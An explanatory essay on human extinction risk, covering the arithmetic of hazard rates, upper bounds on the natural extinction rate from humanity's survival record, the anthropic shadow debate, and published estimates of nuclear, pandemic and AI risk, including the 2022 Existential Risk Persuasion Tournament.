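# Has Human Activity Permanently Raised the Risk of Human Extinction?

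## Extinction rates and the arithmetic of survival

Human extinction is the death of every human being, with no successors. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years, and for almost all of that time only natural events, such as asteroid impacts and the largest volcanic eruptions, could have ended it. That changed in the twentieth century, when people built nuclear weapons. They have since learned to engineer pathogens, and they are now building artificial intelligence (AI) that may come to exceed human abilities in every area. Many of the philosophers and economists who study the subject think these technologies have pushed the yearly chance of extinction far above its old level. If they are right, humanity's chance of surviving for long depends heavily on whether the yearly risk falls again.

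Humanity's chance of surviving a dangerous period depends as much on how long the period lasts as on how high the risk is. A single year with a one-in-ten chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival, provided no such year comes again. A century with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year leaves almost the same 90%. But if that annual risk continues for 5,000 years, about as long as people have had writing, the chance of survival drops below 1%.

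### What the rate measures

The extinction rate (statisticians say "hazard rate") is the chance per year, or per century, that humanity goes extinct, given that it has survived so far. A rate of 0.1% in the year 3000 means that if there are still people when that year begins, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity goes extinct during it. The chance as of today that extinction happens in the year 3000 is smaller, because humanity may go extinct before then.

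The natural baseline is the part of the extinction rate that comes from causes independent of human technology, such as asteroid strikes. Anthropogenic risk comes from human activity, such as nuclear war. The border between them is a little blurred. The philosopher Toby Ord, who surveyed these dangers in *The Precipice* (2020), told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that modern life has changed even the risk from natural pandemics. He said that antibiotics and the germ theory of disease make people safer, while other changes may have made them less safe.

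Extinction is also narrower than existential catastrophe, though the literature often quotes figures for existential catastrophe as if they were figures for extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either premature extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Extinction is one of his four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irremediably flawed way, or reaches it in good shape but later permanently ruins its prospects. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and that nobody can ever escape, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Bostrom also uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began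 on Earth, so if our descendants evolved into another species, that would not count as extinction.

Risks add up differently over time depending on whether they are state risks or transition risks. A state risk recurs for as long as the world stays in some condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which, without deflection efforts, is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it can happen. Holding nuclear arsenals is a human-made state risk. A transition risk arises once, when the world moves from one condition to another, and its size generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. The usual example is the arrival of advanced AI.

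### From a yearly rate to a chance of survival

Suppose the rate is 0.1% a year. Humanity survives the first year with probability 0.999. To survive two years it has to survive the first and then the second, which gives 0.999 × 0.999, and every further year multiplies in another factor. If the rate changes from year to year, so do the factors. For a small rate *r*, the factor 1 − *r* is very nearly $e^{-r}$, and multiplying exponentials amounts to adding their exponents, so the long product collapses into a single sum:

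$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \delta(s)\,ds\right)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance that humanity is alive *t* years from now, and $\delta(s)$ is the extinction rate at time *s*. The integral is the cumulative risk, the rate added up over the period. It can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. A cumulative risk of 1 leaves a 37% chance of survival, 5 leaves 0.7%, and 10 leaves about one chance in 22,000. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) builds its economic model of technology and catastrophe on this survival equation.

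If the extinction rate is constant, cumulative risk is the rate times the number of years. The half-life, the time by which the chance of survival has fallen to 50%, is 0.693 divided by the rate, and the mean survival time is 1 divided by the rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which applies the same mathematics to software, notes that the half-life is the median remaining lifespan from any starting time. A species that had already survived ten half-lives would therefore be no more likely to survive the next one than it was to survive the first.

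Three published rates imply very different futures. The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year and used this to justify giving future costs and benefits somewhat less weight. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at about one in six this century. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's record of survival to derive an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year on the natural extinction rate.

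| Constant rate | Per year | Survive 100 years | Survive 5,000 years | Survive 10,000 years | Half-life | Mean survival time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 90% | 0.7% | 1 in 22,000 | 690 years | 1,000 years |
| Ord's one in six per century | 0.18% | 83% | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 83 million | 380 years | 550 years |
| Ceiling on the natural rate | 1 in 870,000 | 99.99% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 600,000 years | 870,000 years |

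Over one century, the top two rows look survivable and not very different from the third, but over 10,000 years they look much less survivable. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast about his book, Ord gives the lifespan of a typical species as a million years, which is close to the mean in the bottom row.

None of these numbers is a forecast, and the top two need particular care. The Stern Review used its figure to weigh the costs and benefits of climate policy, and others have extended it over millennia. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, does this calculation and finds the one-century result plausible but the 5,000- and 10,000-year results far too low to believe. It also reports the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern overstated the rate at least tenfold. Because survival depends exponentially on the rate, even small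 errors in the rate greatly change the result over long periods. At 0.01% a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years rises from one in 22,000 to 37%.

Ord's one in six covers every existential catastrophe, so the figure for extinction alone must be somewhat lower. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that his estimates are meant only to be of the right order of magnitude. If the true figure were one in sixty, the half-life would be about 4,100 years instead of 380.

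Another problem with converting Ord's one in six into a yearly rate is that it treats all of the risk as state risk. More than half of it comes from AI. Ord's estimate to Wiblin and colleagues was a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century, and humanity may face that danger only once. A one-off 10% risk adds about 0.105 to cumulative risk and nothing after that. If the AI risk is removed and the remaining risk is treated as independent of it, the remainder is about 7.4% per century, which gives a half-life of roughly 900 years. Treating the AI risk as one-off therefore more than doubles the expected span, though 900 years is still very short for a species.

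Transition risks can still add up in the long run, even though each happens only once. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which are deadly. If new technologies keep arriving, one draw a decade with a 1% chance of disaster each time would reduce the odds of survival about as fast as the Stern Review's 0.1% a year.

### When survival can be open-ended

Any constant extinction rate above zero, however small, makes extinction certain eventually, because cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. Humanity has some chance of surviving forever only if the risk summed over all future time is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that this requires the world to be on a path to becoming ever safer.

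The extinction rate must also fall fast enough for the cumulative risk to stay finite. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% a year and falls in proportion to 1/*t*, with the first halving taking a century. After 10,000 years it is down to about 1 in 100,000 a year. Yet each further tenfold increase in elapsed time adds about 0.23 to the cumulative risk, because the periods lengthen as fast as the rate falls, so the total grows without limit. If the rate instead falls like 1/*t*², from the same start and on the same hundred-year scale, the total over all time is 0.1, and humanity has a 90% chance of never going extinct. For declines of the form $t^{-k}$, the total is finite when *k* is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise.

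The 1/*t* case corresponds to Lindy's law, under which the longer something has lasted, the longer it can expect to last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long detectable signs of alien technology might persist, shows that if expected remaining life is proportional to age, the chance of surviving to a given age follows a power law. Such a power law implies an extinction rate that falls like 1/*t*. A civilisation that obeyed Lindy's law would therefore face a lower risk of extinction each year, but it would still be certain to die out eventually.

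Even if extinction is certain eventually, it may not be likely soon. In the 1/*t* example, humanity has a 63% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 40% chance of lasting a million. A rate can also meet the condition and still make extinction very likely. If the 1/*t*² decline began at 5% a year instead of 0.1%, the total would be 5 and the chance of survival would be 0.7%. The condition concerns an infinite future, which natural hazards would presumably cut short in any case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore count only catastrophes caused by humans, so "survival" in their model means lasting until a natural hazard causes extinction. The chance of surviving any finite period depends on the total over that period.

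### Has it risen, will it stay up, and for how long?

The title question contains three questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to the next.

Ord thinks the rate has risen, and dates the change to the atomic bomb. He told Fitch that this was when the risks humanity posed to itself overtook the natural background risk. In *Will we cause our own extinction?*, an earlier talk about extinction alone, Ord (2015) argued that human causes produce at least ten times as much risk as natural ones, though he granted that it is very hard to put bounds on the human share. A sceptic will focus on that difficulty. Bostrom reports that people who have looked into it typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, and he adds that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment.

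According to the time of perils hypothesis, the extinction rate is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the dangerous period. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Thorstad quantifies the hypothesis as fewer than 50 centuries of high risk, followed by a risk of less than 1% per century. Thorstad finds the arguments for such a fall unconvincing. A constant risk of 1% per century gives a half-life of only 6,900 years, so a rate just under that limit would still be far too high for humanity to be likely to survive for millions of years.

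Whether extinction becomes likely depends on how high the risk is and how long it stays there. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a period as risky as the present could last only "a handful of centuries" before humanity either failed or brought the risk down. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity has a 40% chance of surviving five centuries and under 3% of surviving twenty. At 1% per century, the chance of extinction over five centuries is only about 5%, and Ord accepts that someone who believed in a risk that low could expect the period to last a very long time. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something will make humanity safe for good at 5 or 10%. Even a chance that small would raise the odds of lasting 10,000 years far above the Stern Review's one in 22,000, because anyone unsure of the future rate has to average over safe futures as well as dangerous ones.

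## How low the natural rate is

Nobody can measure the natural extinction rate of *Homo sapiens* directly, because the species has never gone extinct. Adding up the estimated chances that each known natural hazard would kill everyone would leave out undiscovered hazards, and the individual estimates are very uncertain. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started instead from how long people have already survived, because long survival is evidence against a high rate, whatever the hazards are.

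### Working back from survival

The method assumes a constant extinction rate *r* from natural causes, so the chance of surviving *t* years is $e^{-rt}$. Since *t* is known but *r* is not, the expression serves as a likelihood, giving the chance that humanity would have lasted as long as it has under each candidate rate.

We assume that humans have survived for 200,000 years, a round figure based on Ethiopian fossils about 195,000 years old. If the natural extinction rate were 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been $e^{-200}$, or about 1 in $10^{87}$, so we can dismiss that rate. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance is about one in a million, and at 1 in 87,000 it is one in ten. At 1 in 100 million, the very low rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use for comparison, it is 99.8%.

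For a chosen likelihood *L*, the ceiling on the rate is $r = \ln(1/L)/t$. The ceiling is inversely proportional to the length of the record, $t$, so it depends heavily on when one starts counting.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Ceiling at a relative likelihood of 1 in 10 | Ceiling at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
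| Modern human fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These figures are upper limits on the natural rate, not estimates of it. The lower the rate, the more likely our survival so far would be, but rates of 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10 billion a year would both make 200,000 years of survival very likely, so we cannot tell from the survival record which is closer to the truth. Estimating the rate requires a further assumption. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses a rule for systems that have never failed, which divides 1 by three times the number of periods without a failure. For 200,000 years, that gives about 1 in 600,000 a year.

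The two columns also differ greatly in the strength of their evidence. A relative likelihood of one in ten is modest evidence. Someone who initially thought a rate of 1 in 87,000 was ten times more likely than a negligible one would end up undecided between them. A likelihood of one in a million would overcome almost any starting opinion. The figure of 1 in 870,000 combines the weaker standard with the longest record, that of our genus, in which several other species died out while our ancestors survived. The ceilings based on *Homo sapiens* alone are safer.

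Fossils give some support to the assumption of a constant extinction rate. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that a species' chance of extinction does not depend on how long it has already existed. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems*, tested this on fossil mammals. If Van Valen was right, the logarithm of the share of genera still alive should fall in a straight line over time. For even-toed hoofed mammals, such as antelopes and pigs, a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation, compared with 85% for a model in which the risk of extinction rises with a genus's age and 64% for one in which it falls. The constant rate also gave the best fit for most other orders of mammals.

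Even if the rate varied, the same calculation puts a ceiling on its average over the whole period. That ceiling still applies today if technology, a larger population or a wider geographic range has made people safer than their ancestors were, and it fails for the present only if the risk has gone up.

### Only survivors can look back

If humans had died out after 10,000 years, nobody would be here to estimate the natural extinction rate. Anyone who makes that estimate belongs to a species that survived long enough to develop science. If developing science always takes a very long time, they will find that their species has a long record of survival, however dangerous the world has been.

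Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding a second event to their model, the point at which humans become observers who can study their own record. They then recalculated the likelihood using only the histories in which humans become observers before going extinct. The answer depends on how long observers take to arise, and they tried four models of that timing.

In the simplest model, a single chance event, such as a mutation that made language possible, produces observers and is equally likely in any year. The ceiling stays the same if the event tends to happen quickly, and high extinction rates become slightly more plausible if it tends to happen slowly. Even for an event so improbable that it would typically take billions of years, the likelihood becomes $e^{-rt}(1+rt)$, which raises the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000 and the ceiling of 1 in 14,000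 to about 1 in 12,000.

The shift is small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that produce observers produce them early. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years, while observers take a million years on average to appear. Nearly every species would die out before producing observers. The rare exceptions would produce them after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would look back on a short history. A history of 200,000 years would still be extremely unlikely in such a world.

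Of two other models, one makes the step more likely as time passes, perhaps because the population grows, and the other requires several steps in sequence, such as tools, then language, then writing. A gentle increase or only two steps changes the result little, and the typical observer in the same dangerous world looks back on about 2,000 years. A steep increase or a long sequence makes a long record much weaker evidence of a low extinction rate, because early observers become nearly impossible. For a 200,000-year record to be unsurprising at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the sequence needs about 16 steps. The chance of observers arising within 10,000 years is then below one in a trillion, and within 100,000 years it is below 0.02%.

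In the fourth model, the most extreme, observers arise after exactly $\tau$ years. Every observer must therefore find at least $\tau$ years of past survival, so only the years after that count as evidence, and the likelihood becomes $e^{-r(t-\tau)}$. If the wait took 195,000 of the 200,000 years, the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 would rise to about 1 in 2,200, and if it took all 200,000, there would be no ceiling.

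Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the fixed wait as implausible, since biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of lasting 200,000 years is $e^{-20}$, or about one in 485 million (their paper gives one in 200 million). Anyone who thinks humanity has lived with that rate must accept that it survived against those odds. They must also think that an early start to science was even less likely, because otherwise most observers living with such a rate would be early ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues grant that science may have been highly unlikely to begin within 10,000 years of the first modern humans, but they consider it exceptionally overconfident to put the odds below one in 200 million.

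They also cite archaeological evidence. Modern human behaviour, such as symbolic art and finely made blades, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but signs of art and advanced tools in Africa date from as early as 164,000 years ago. If the timing of that change could vary by more than 100,000 years, the timing of science could presumably vary too, although making art and blades is very different from dating fossils.

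Climate is a more serious candidate for a fixed wait. Baum notes that civilisation may have needed the favourable climate of the past 10,000 years to arise, in which case even very capable people would have had to wait for that climate. But *Homo sapiens* also lived through an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. If civilisation could have begun then, the wait was not fixed, and our species' survival through the roughly 100,000 years between the two warm periods is still evidence against a high natural extinction rate.

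### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) drew a much broader conclusion from the same worry. *Anthropic Shadow* argues that people systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have prevented their own existence. The "shadow" is the set of past events that nobody could be alive to discover.

Their example is a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in any million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Given that people are still here, the chance that such an eruption happened in the last million years is

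$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{1}{11}$$

The true chance is one half, so they conclude that an estimate based on the past would be 5.5 times too low. The error is larger for deadlier events and has no limit for events that nobody could survive. They write that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events, which by definition include human extinction. If they are right, the survival record cannot by itself put an upper limit on the natural rate. Only outside evidence could do that, such as surveys of asteroids or of exploding stars in other galaxies.

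The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he points out that 1 in 11 is the frequency to expect in the record if one already knows that the chance is one half. A geologist has the opposite problem, knowing the frequency and wanting the chance. Suppose a record of *n* periods contains *k* eruptions, none of them fatal. If the chance of an eruption is *p* and the chance of surviving one is *q*, the probability of that record is proportional to

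$$p^k(1-p)^{n-k}q^k$$

The last factor is the same for every value of *p*, so it does not affect which value is best supported. That value is *k*/*n*, the frequency in the record. Ćirković and colleagues derive the same expression when they extend their model to a series of disasters, though they do not draw this conclusion from it.

A planet with survivors on it has probably had fewer eruptions than its true rate would suggest, so its record makes eruptions look too rare. But long survival is also more likely on planets where eruptions really are rare, and the two effects cancel out. Thomas thinks that defenders of the shadow count the first effect and neglect the second. For eruptions that nobody could survive, he compares the record to 1,000 coin tosses that all landed tails, which would be excellent evidence that the chance of heads is close to zero.

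Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, whose planet faces no such danger. She could have watched humanity die out, so nothing about Earth's past is hidden from her, and 200,000 years of human survival would persuade her that the extinction rate is low. A human can know everything about Earth that Jill knows. The only evidence the two cannot share is each one's knowledge of who they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change their estimate of the extinction rate.

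By the same reasoning, Thomas thinks Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to correct their ceiling. They take it as given that humans became observers and ask what the length of the record adds. But surviving long enough to become observers is itself evidence of a low rate. Counting all the evidence gives the original $e^{-rt}$ again, multiplied by a number that does not depend on the rate. This holds even if the wait for observers was fixed.

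Researchers still disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from their long lives, because he would have found some centenarians anyway. If he had enrolled the same ten people when they were young and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a good deal. The shadow argument treats humanity like the first group. Thomas thinks we should reason about extinction as we would about an ordinary coin, without first imagining that we do not know who or where we are. He admits that this starting point is controversial. Even if he is wrong, the ceiling on the natural rate can still hold, because the correction seriously weakens it only if the time observers took to appear was also close to fixed.

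Even some who accept the anthropic shadow think its effect is limited. *A Pin and a Balloon*, a paper on runaway global warming, estimates that in most plausible cases the shadow shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years.

### Other species and known hazards

Other evidence is less biased by the fact that only survivors can study it. Human existence today depends little on whether a particular antelope species died out or an asteroid struck hundreds of millions of years ago. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore compared their upper limit on the natural extinction rate with the fossil record and with the frequency of known catastrophes.

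| Evidence | Rate or frequency |
|---|---|
| Extinction of a mammal species, highest fossil estimate | 1 in 560,000 a year |
| Extinction of a mammal species, last 66 million years | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| Median lifespan of a hominin species | 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | every 500,000 years |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | every 6 million years |
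| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km | every 17,000 years (an older estimate gave 1.1 million) |
| Flood basalt, a vast outpouring of lava | every 32 million years |
| Dangerously close supernova | every 100 million years |
| Mass extinction, counting the five largest | less than one per 100 million years |
| Mass extinction, counting 18 | every 30 million years |

Both mammal rates are well below the ceiling of 1 in 87,000. The higher one exceeds the ceiling of 1 in 870,000, which is another reason not to rely on that figure. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, although large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with a higher risk.

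The hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, are a closer comparison. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Treating the median lifespan of hominin species as a half-life gives an extinction rate of between 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million a year. Our lineage probably drove some of these species to extinction, so this rate may not be wholly natural.

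Of the catastrophes in the table, only large eruptions are frequent enough to push the natural extinction risk above the ceiling of 1 in 87,000, and they would do so only if about one in five or more killed everyone. Humans survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. Later evidence points to a milder event than Ćirković and colleagues describe; they cite the view that it may have cut humanity to around 1,000 people. People in South Africa thrived both before and after it, and Baum cites climate modelling that puts the cooling at less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where people lived. If humans had survived only by luck, other species should show the damage, but most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time.

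The eruptions that researchers have linked to mass extinctions are flood basalts, which are much rarer. Similarly, an asteroid a kilometre across may well not cause a global catastrophe, and impacts big enough to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years. Baum reports that astronomers have found more than 90% of the large asteroids and comets that pass near the Earth, and that none of these is on course to hit it.

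### Natural hazards in a changed world

The ceiling applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. It excludes nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945, and may also exclude natural hazards that modern life has made worse.

Disease is the clearest case. Manheim (2018) argued in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* that the risk of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests, partly because the risk changes over time. For most of human history, a deadly pathogen might have wiped out one isolated group and left no trace for archaeologists. Now travellers could carry it around the world in days. A larger population also has more contact with wildlife, the source of many new diseases. Modern medicine and public health reduce the risk, but nobody knows the net effect.

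Published estimates of the extinction risk from natural pandemics are nonetheless low. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports that participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 0.05% by 2100, or about 1 in 180,000 a year. Ord's figure, which covers all existential catastrophes, is 0.01% over a century, or about 1 in a million a year. Both estimates are based on judgment, so they cannot settle whether the risk has risen.

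Baum extends the argument to most natural hazards. He documents seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when the impact of an object from space prompted a military reaction, and he fears that someone could mistake a future impact for a nuclear attack. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an American missile-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected Soviet jamming. Solar storms of that size would have done early humans almost no harm. Even a moderate volcanic eruption could now cause worldwide disruption if it happened near Taiwan's chip factories or a major shipping lane. Baum concludes that we can learn very little from 200,000 years of human survival about the risks that modern civilisation faces from nature.

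Much of Baum's case concerns the collapse of civilisation, though, and the ceiling applies only to extinction. A solar storm that destroyed power grids across the world would be terrible, but it is hard to see how it would kill every farmer and fisherman. Baum accepts that, because humanity has survived so long, natural hazards that would kill everyone are very unlikely to be frequent.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipated the problem of amplified hazards, and they use the ceiling to measure the amplification. If natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, modern conditions must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be, or 870 times on the strictest ceiling. When the risk from a natural hazard is more than twice the ceiling, most of that risk comes from human activity. So if Baum's scenarios are as dangerous as he fears, they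 add mainly to anthropogenic risk, and the natural baseline stays low.

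## Whether human activity has raised the rate

Technology has added extinction risk, but it has also removed some, through medicine and asteroid tracking. It can only have removed a little natural risk, because there was very little to begin with. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that total natural risk cannot be much higher than about 1 in 10,000 per century. On that figure, human activity has raised the extinction rate if all human causes together carry more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each century. Most published estimates are far above that, but it is hard to know how much to trust them, because nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against past cases.

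### The case for a rise

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues multiply his estimate by an assumed 0.1% chance that a nuclear war would end humanity through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight that crops need. His lower figure gives a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year. That is more than four times the most cautious upper limit on the natural rate, 1 in 14,000 a year, and more than 250 times the lowest limit, 1 in 870,000.

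This figure is only for the worst year, though. If 1962 had been the only dangerous year of the 81 since 1945, the average over the whole period would be about 1 in 240,000 a year, far below the natural ceiling of 1 in 14,000. The average would reach that ceiling only if the chance that a nuclear war kills everyone were about 1.7% instead of 0.1%. Nobody knows the true chance, and the whole calculation depends on it. Other years also carried some risk, so the true average is higher than the one based on 1962 alone. Still, the missile crisis does not prove that nuclear weapons have kept the extinction rate above the natural ceiling ever since.

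Later evidence has weakened Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' second example. They cite a rough suggestion that there is a 1% chance of 20°C of warming, which would make most of the planet uninhabitable. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4°C. Some extreme outcomes remain possible, such as the break-up of cloud layers at very high carbon dioxide concentrations. Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, also judged that climate risk was falling, but that the Russian invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race had raised the risk of nuclear war.

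The largest contrast comes from Ord, who puts the risk from nature at 1 in 10,000 per century and the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes this century at 1 in 6, nearly 1,700 times as high. But existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction, and this matters most for his AI estimate. Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues that he sees about an even chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a one in five chance that humanity fails to stay in charge of its future. Multiplying the two gives his 10% chance that humanity loses control for good, an outcome people might survive.

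Engineered pandemics are closer to a pure extinction risk, and Ord puts that risk at 1 in 30, over 300 times his figure for natural pandemics. He reasons that natural pathogens evolve to spread and kill their hosts only so far as this helps them spread, whereas a weapons programme or a doomsday cult could aim directly at killing people. He attributes little of the danger to laboratories that make existing diseases somewhat worse for research, since the results would still resemble wild diseases, which have great trouble reaching everyone. Even if Ord has overestimated the risk from engineered pandemics tenfold, it alone would still be over 30 times his estimate of natural risk.

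### What survival since 1945 can prove

The long record of human survival put a useful ceiling on the natural rate, but the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 are too short a record to give a useful one for the nuclear age. At a relative likelihood of one in ten, the ceiling is ln(10)/81, or about 2.8% a year. At one in a million, the standard behind the 1 in 14,000 figure for natural risk, it is 17% a year.

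These ceilings rule out almost no rate that anyone believes. If the rate since 1945 had been Ord's one in six per century, humanity would have had an 86% chance of lasting this long. At 1% a year, a rate at which humanity would typically die out within 70 years, the chance would have been 44%, so a perfectly safe world would have made our survival only about twice as likely. At Ord's rate, the chance of survival would not fall to one in ten until about 1,260 years after 1945, around the year 3200. Our survival so far is even weaker evidence about AI and engineered pathogens, because the most dangerous versions of both did not exist for most of the 81 years since 1945.

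### The 2022 tournament

Researchers have therefore asked people to estimate the risk. The most careful attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts, most of them specialists in particular risks. The institute defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

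*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes the forecasting procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them after discussion in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and revised their forecasts again. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and reasoning and could revise once more. Because the organisers could not reward accuracy about extinction in 2100, they offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and on some questions they also rewarded participants for predicting their peers' forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

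In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts in the relevant fields. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Spread evenly over the 78 years from the end of 2022, 1% becomes about 1 in 7,800 a year and 6% about 1 in 1,300. Both exceed every ceiling on the natural rate. The superforecasters' figure is nearly twice the most cautious ceiling and 11 times the ceiling of 1 in 87,000, while the experts' figure is 11 times the first and 69 times the second.

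The breakdown by cause gives less support to the claim that the rate was already high before AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, nuclear war 0.074% and engineered pathogens 0.01%. Their nuclear figure comes to about 1 in 105,000 a year, roughly ten times Ord's estimate for all natural causes but still below the ceiling of 1 in 87,000. The experts gave nuclear war 0.55% and AI 3%. Both groups thought that human causes had raised the extinction rate or soon would, but the superforecasters attributed most of the rise to AI, which could not yet kill everyone when they made their forecasts.

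### From a forecast to a yearly rate

Dividing a forecast evenly over 78 years hides any change in the yearly risk. Clancy needed the timing because he was weighing the benefits of faster science against the danger that it will help people design deadlier viruses sooner. Forecasters in the tournament had estimated the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. Clancy used the differences between those estimates to infer yearly rates.

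Suppose the chance of at least one such pandemic is $p_1$ by the first date and $p_2$ by the second. If the yearly rate is constant between the two dates, the survival equation gives

$$\delta = \frac{1}{t_2 - t_1}\,\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}$$

For example, the superforecasters gave engineered pandemics a 0.25% chance by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. The chance of avoiding one during the 20 years in between is 0.985/0.9975, which works out at 0.06% a year. Applying the formula to all the medians gives these yearly rates:

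| Pandemic killing over 1% of humanity | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Engineered, experts | 0.15% | 0.36% | 0.05% |
| Natural, experts | 0.13% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

Both groups expected the engineered risk to at least double after 2030. The steep fall in the experts' figures after 2050 may mean little, because it depends on a small difference between two medians (8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100), and that difference may not reflect any one person's view.

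Clancy assumes in his economic model that the yearly risk jumps once biotechnology passes some threshold. If the danger starts later, the same forecast implies a higher yearly risk. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is 1 in 7,800 a year if the danger begins at once, but about 1 in 5,000 if it all falls after 2050. Using this approach, Clancy finds that the experts' yearly extinction risk from biological catastrophes is 140 times the superforecasters', although their estimates of the yearly death rate differ only by a factor of 20. The two groups disagreed much less about whether large numbers of people would die than about whether everyone would. Clancy considers these forecasts the best available, though not necessarily right, and leans towards the superforecasters.

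### How the forecasters have scored

So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate, and that both groups beat a sample of the educated public by a wide margin. Individually, however, neither beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

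The forecasters' worst errors were about AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world achieved.

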